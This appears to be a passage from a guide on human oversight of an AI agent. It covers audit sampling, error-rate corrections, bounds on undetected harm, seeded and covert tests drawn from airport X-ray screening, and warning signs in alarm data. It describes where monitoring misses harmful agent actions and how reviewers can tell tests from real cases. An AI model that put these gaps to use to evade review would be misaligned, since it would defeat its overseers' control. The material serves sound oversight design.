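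The same calculation is much less useful below the loose threshold, where each find counts as 9,491 ÷ 2, or about 4,750 cases. In 100 days there is a 98% chance of finding nothing, which gives an estimate of zero. Otherwise the auditor will most likely find one case, which gives an estimate of 47 a day. The average over many such periods is the true figure of 1, but no single estimate is close to it. The team should report the two estimates separately, so that one lucky find doesn't obscure the more precise figure.

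Pinterest varies the chance of selection continuously. In its daily system, the chance is proportional to the number of views multiplied by a risk score plus a small constant. The constant gives even content with a very low score some chance of selection. For a deference trigger, the possible loss could replace the number of views. The score affects only which cases are checked and is never used as evidence that a case is harmful.

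Auditors' false positives can distort the estimate more than their misses do. As Dobi and colleagues calculate, if one case in 1,000 is harmful and the labeller wrongly flags one harmless case in 1,000, about half of the apparent finds are false. Among the running example's unreviewed cases, the same error rate would produce about 10 false finds for every 3 real ones. If the team knows the labeller's error rates, it can correct the estimate with

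true share = (measured share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*),

where *f* is the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged and *r* is the share of harmful cases recognized. The correction is fragile when harm is rare. With a measured share of 0.13% and *r* at 90%, the true share comes out at 0.033% if *f* is 0.10%, but at 0.011% if *f* is 0.12%. With only 10 checks a day, it is simpler to have a second person examine every apparent find.

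A model can check far more cases than people can. Pinterest uses a language model to label its sample, which costs less than a tenth as much as human review. A model that checked 1,000 of the unreviewed cases each day would come across a harmful one about every three days. If it wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless cases, the rate Anthropic measured for its two-stage classifier, people would have to examine about 4 harmless cases a day. But the model may miss the same subtle cases the trigger missed, so people should also check some of the cases it clears.

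Human audits use part of the attention budget. Ten checks a day replace the 10 weakest alarms, which contain about 0.3 harmful cases. Even if all the checks are on cases between the thresholds, reviewers find only 0.05 harmful cases a day this way, so the team catches slightly fewer until it uses the results to improve the trigger. With a screener, reviewers have room for about 40 more cases a day, so audits don't displace any alarms. If reviewers checked 30 of the 450 alarms the screener clears each day, they would find a harmful one about every 33 days. Because the audited actions have already run, audits can also wait for a quiet hour, and the auditor may be able to see what the actions did.

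When a check finds a lost true alarm, the right response depends on how it was lost. If it scored just below the threshold, the designer can set a minimum score for that type of action. If the screener cleared it, actions of that type should go directly to a person until the team has a reliable pass rate for them. If it was inside a group, the grouping rule is too broad.

### What it means when an audit finds nothing

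Most audits in the running example will find nothing, but the rule of three still gives a bound on the share of cases that are harmful. If *n* random checks find no harmful cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for that share is about 3/*n*. This is the share *p* at which *n* checks would have a 5% chance of finding nothing, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. The earlier figure of about 540 clean reviews for one kind of case comes from the same calculation (3 ÷ 0.56%).

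If 10 random checks a day find no harmful cases for 30 days, at most about 1% of the cases being sampled are harmful. That is up to 99 harmful cases a day if the checks are drawn from all unreviewed cases, or about 4 if they are drawn only from cases between the thresholds. Showing that no more than 3 harmful cases a day go unreviewed would take 9,900 random checks that find no harmful cases, or about 2.7 years at 10 checks a day.

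A search for something rare is expected to find nothing whether or not it exists, as *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* points out about a search for cancer markers. If 3 of the 9,900 cases are harmful, 300 random checks have a 91% chance of missing all of them. If the checks are drawn only from cases between the thresholds, the chance is 23%.

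The limit is an upper bound, so it doesn't mean that 99 harmful cases a day are probably getting through. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that in drug safety the rule can make unobserved side effects look more common than they are. The rule also assumes that the checks would have detected any harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the methods were, as well as how many people were studied and for how long. If auditors recognize only 90% of harmful cases, the limit rises to about 3.3/*n*. The count should start again whenever the agent gets a new model or the trigger changes, because the earlier checks covered a different set of cases.

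### Seeded tests at airport checkpoints

Airports have run seeded tests for decades under the name threat image projection. The X-ray system adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. When a security officer presses the button to report a suspected threat, the system shows whether it added the threat. If it did, the officer checks the image again without the added picture. If not, staff search the bag. The system records every hit and miss.

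In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 of these tests, taken by 728 officers at one European airport over four years. To find how many tests it takes to tell good officers from weaker ones, they measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between officers. Early in the period, about 100 tests per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for comparing groups. By the end it took 189, because nearly everyone scored high and the differences had shrunk. A reliability of 0.9, the ideal if scores have consequences for individuals, took between 357 and 728 tests per officer in six months.

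The researchers also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers who did better on the projected images also did better on the covert tests, so the scores reflect how well officers detect real items. But officers caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for projected ones. The catch rate on seeded tests is therefore best for comparing reviewers or tracking changes over time, and it probably overstates the share of real harmful cases that reviewers catch.

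In the running example, five seeded tests a day for 20 days make 100 tests. If reviewers catch 85, the 95% interval for their true catch rate on such tests runs from about 77% to 91%. This is consistent with the 90% the designer assumed and rules out a drop to 60%. Estimates for individual reviewers are much less precise. If five reviewers share the tests equally and one catches 17 of 20, that reviewer's interval runs from 64% to 95%.

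The tests may make reviewers look harder, so the catch rate can fall back when temporary testing ends. If testing is permanent, it is part of normal working conditions, so the measured rate applies for as long as the tests continue.

Covert tests can show whether the trigger would flag a harmful case, unlike tests placed among the alarms. A team could have an agent attempt a harmful-looking action on a copy of a system, so that the case passes through the trigger and any screener before it reaches a reviewer. If these attempts resemble the real harmful cases, reviewers should stop about 63% of them under the strict threshold, because the trigger flags 70% and reviewers catch 90% of those. A much lower figure means the team's estimate of one of those two rates is wrong.

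### Whether the tests keep reviewers alert

Airports also use projected threats to counter the low-prevalence effect, people's tendency to miss rare targets, and some evidence supports this. *Carnegie Mellon Study Suggests Repetition of Rare Events Could Reduce Screening Mistakes* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2013) describes an experiment in which 108 people watched simulated security video for two hours while counting hats. Those who were shown two threats missed about 45% of them, and those who were shown 25 missed about 25%.

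Fewer misses don't necessarily mean people have become better at telling threats from harmless items. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding test images raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of its two experiments, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms, with no convincing gain in their ability to distinguish targets from other items. They had mostly become more willing to answer yes. That shift can still be worthwhile for a deference trigger if a missed deletion does far more damage than a wrongly blocked action.

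The same paper reviews earlier work suggesting that tests have to resemble the harm reviewers need to catch. Frequently showing people one kind of tool helped them find a different, rare tool, but frequently showing them water bottles didn't help them find guns. Tests that all involve database deletions may therefore do little to help a reviewer notice a leaked password. The paper also reports that the effect of a short burst of frequent targets wears off within a few dozen images, so the benefit of a training session on Monday morning won't last the week.

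The benefit of feedback is less certain. In experiments on spotting fake identity cards, *When experience does not promote expertise* found that telling people whether each answer was right didn't stop them from missing rare fakes. A review tool can avoid constantly telling reviewers that nothing was wrong by giving feedback only on seeded tests, the only cases whose answers are known in advance.

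Five tests a day raise the share of alarms worth stopping only from 7% to about 11%. This increase is small compared with those in these experiments, so a designer shouldn't expect the tests to make reviewers much more alert. At 4.8 minutes each, the tests take 24 minutes of the team's eight reviewer-hours. If they displace the five weakest alarms, reviewers catch about 0.14 fewer harmful cases a day. Knowing the catch rate is worth that loss, even if reviewers become no more alert.

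### When reviewers recognize the tests

If reviewers can tell which cases are tests, the measured catch rate rises while the real one stays the same. Suppose they recognize 30 of the 100 tests and catch all 30. If they catch 85 tests in total, they catch only 55 of the 70 they mistake for real cases, or 79%.

Airport officers do notice that some projected threats are fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 projected images and judged that 34% showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. These problems were much more common for loose items in a tray (65%) than for bags (8%). They could lead officers to look for flaws in the image instead of looking for weapons.

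The effect on scores was modest. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 other officers search the same images. The officers caught items that lined up badly with the rest of the bag about 6.5 percentage points more often than other items. These badly aligned items appeared in about one image in six. Without them, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

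Tests may be easier to recognize in text and records than in X-rays. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, sends its own analysts invented cases through the normal police channels. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that analysts completed 901 of these cases and recognized 51. The clues included neat handwriting, consecutive case numbers, and a gun from the laboratory's own collection. For an agent's actions, similar clues might be a customer with no history or a batch of tests all created at 9:00.

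The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for spotting a test and charges them $1 for a wrong guess. They have to explain what gave the test away, which helps staff make the next one more realistic. The reward also made analysts very aware of the programme, so a team that copies it should check that reviewers aren't spending their time hunting for tests. Making tests realistic takes work, and Hundl and colleagues suggest that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff, although a software team can generate and submit its tests automatically.

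It is safest to build tests from past harmful cases, with the names and details changed. The team should retire tests that nearly everyone catches, and leave any that reviewers reported as fakes out of the catch rate. A test must be harmless if someone approves it. Anthropic's experiment ensured this by changing only the displayed command. When a reviewer stops an alarm and learns that it wasn't a test, the tool should make clear that the case still needs investigation. Buser and colleagues warn that airport officers may wrongly take "no fictional threat here" to mean that the bag is safe.

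### Warning signs and what to change

Results from seeded tests accumulate slowly, so a team should also track figures it can calculate from every alarm. The table lists each sign with its most likely cause and the change it should prompt.

| Sign | Likely cause | Change to the design |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on tests falls late in a session | Tiredness | Shorten sessions or rotate tasks |
| Catch rate is low from the start of a session | Reviewers expect false alarms | Raise precision with a screener or by fixing noisy rules |
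| Decision time and catch rate fall together | Too many alarms an hour | Lower the hourly cap |
| Approval rate rises but catch rate holds | More alarms are harmless | Raise the minimum expected saving |
| Backlog grows for several days | More alarms than reviewers can handle | Raise the threshold or add reviewers |
| One source's share of alarms jumps | A fault or a flood | Group its alarms, limit its places or pause it |

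Decision time and approval rate can change without any loss of accuracy. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) let 22 airport officers examine bags for up to an hour instead of the usual 20 minutes. As a session went on, officers decided faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search, but their detection of projected threats declined only when the workload was high. The officers could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes, so the study may understate the effect of a compulsory hour. An earlier study cited in the paper also found a decline only under a heavy load, above 5.4 images a minute, where the catch rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. A team that sees decisions speeding up should therefore check the hourly load before shortening everyone's shifts.

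The approval rate can still give the earliest warning. In the running example, a careful reviewer stops about 12 of 100 alarms a day, or 60 in a five-day week, counting both harmful cases and mistakes. If the weekly number drops to 30, the change is too large to be chance, but the week's 25 seeded tests might not reveal a problem yet. The team can then plant more tests for a few days to find out whether reviewers have stopped looking or the agent has behaved better.

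Each source's share of the alarms can reveal changes too slow to trigger a flood limit. If one of the 20 sources rises from 5 alarms a day to 15 over a month, it never reaches a limit of 30, but it now takes up a large part of the budget. A source that goes quiet also matters, because a broken log or an overly broad filter may be hiding its alarms. If each source normally raises 5 independent alarms a day, any of the 20 would go silent for two days running by chance only about once in three years. The next day's audit checks should go to the silent source.
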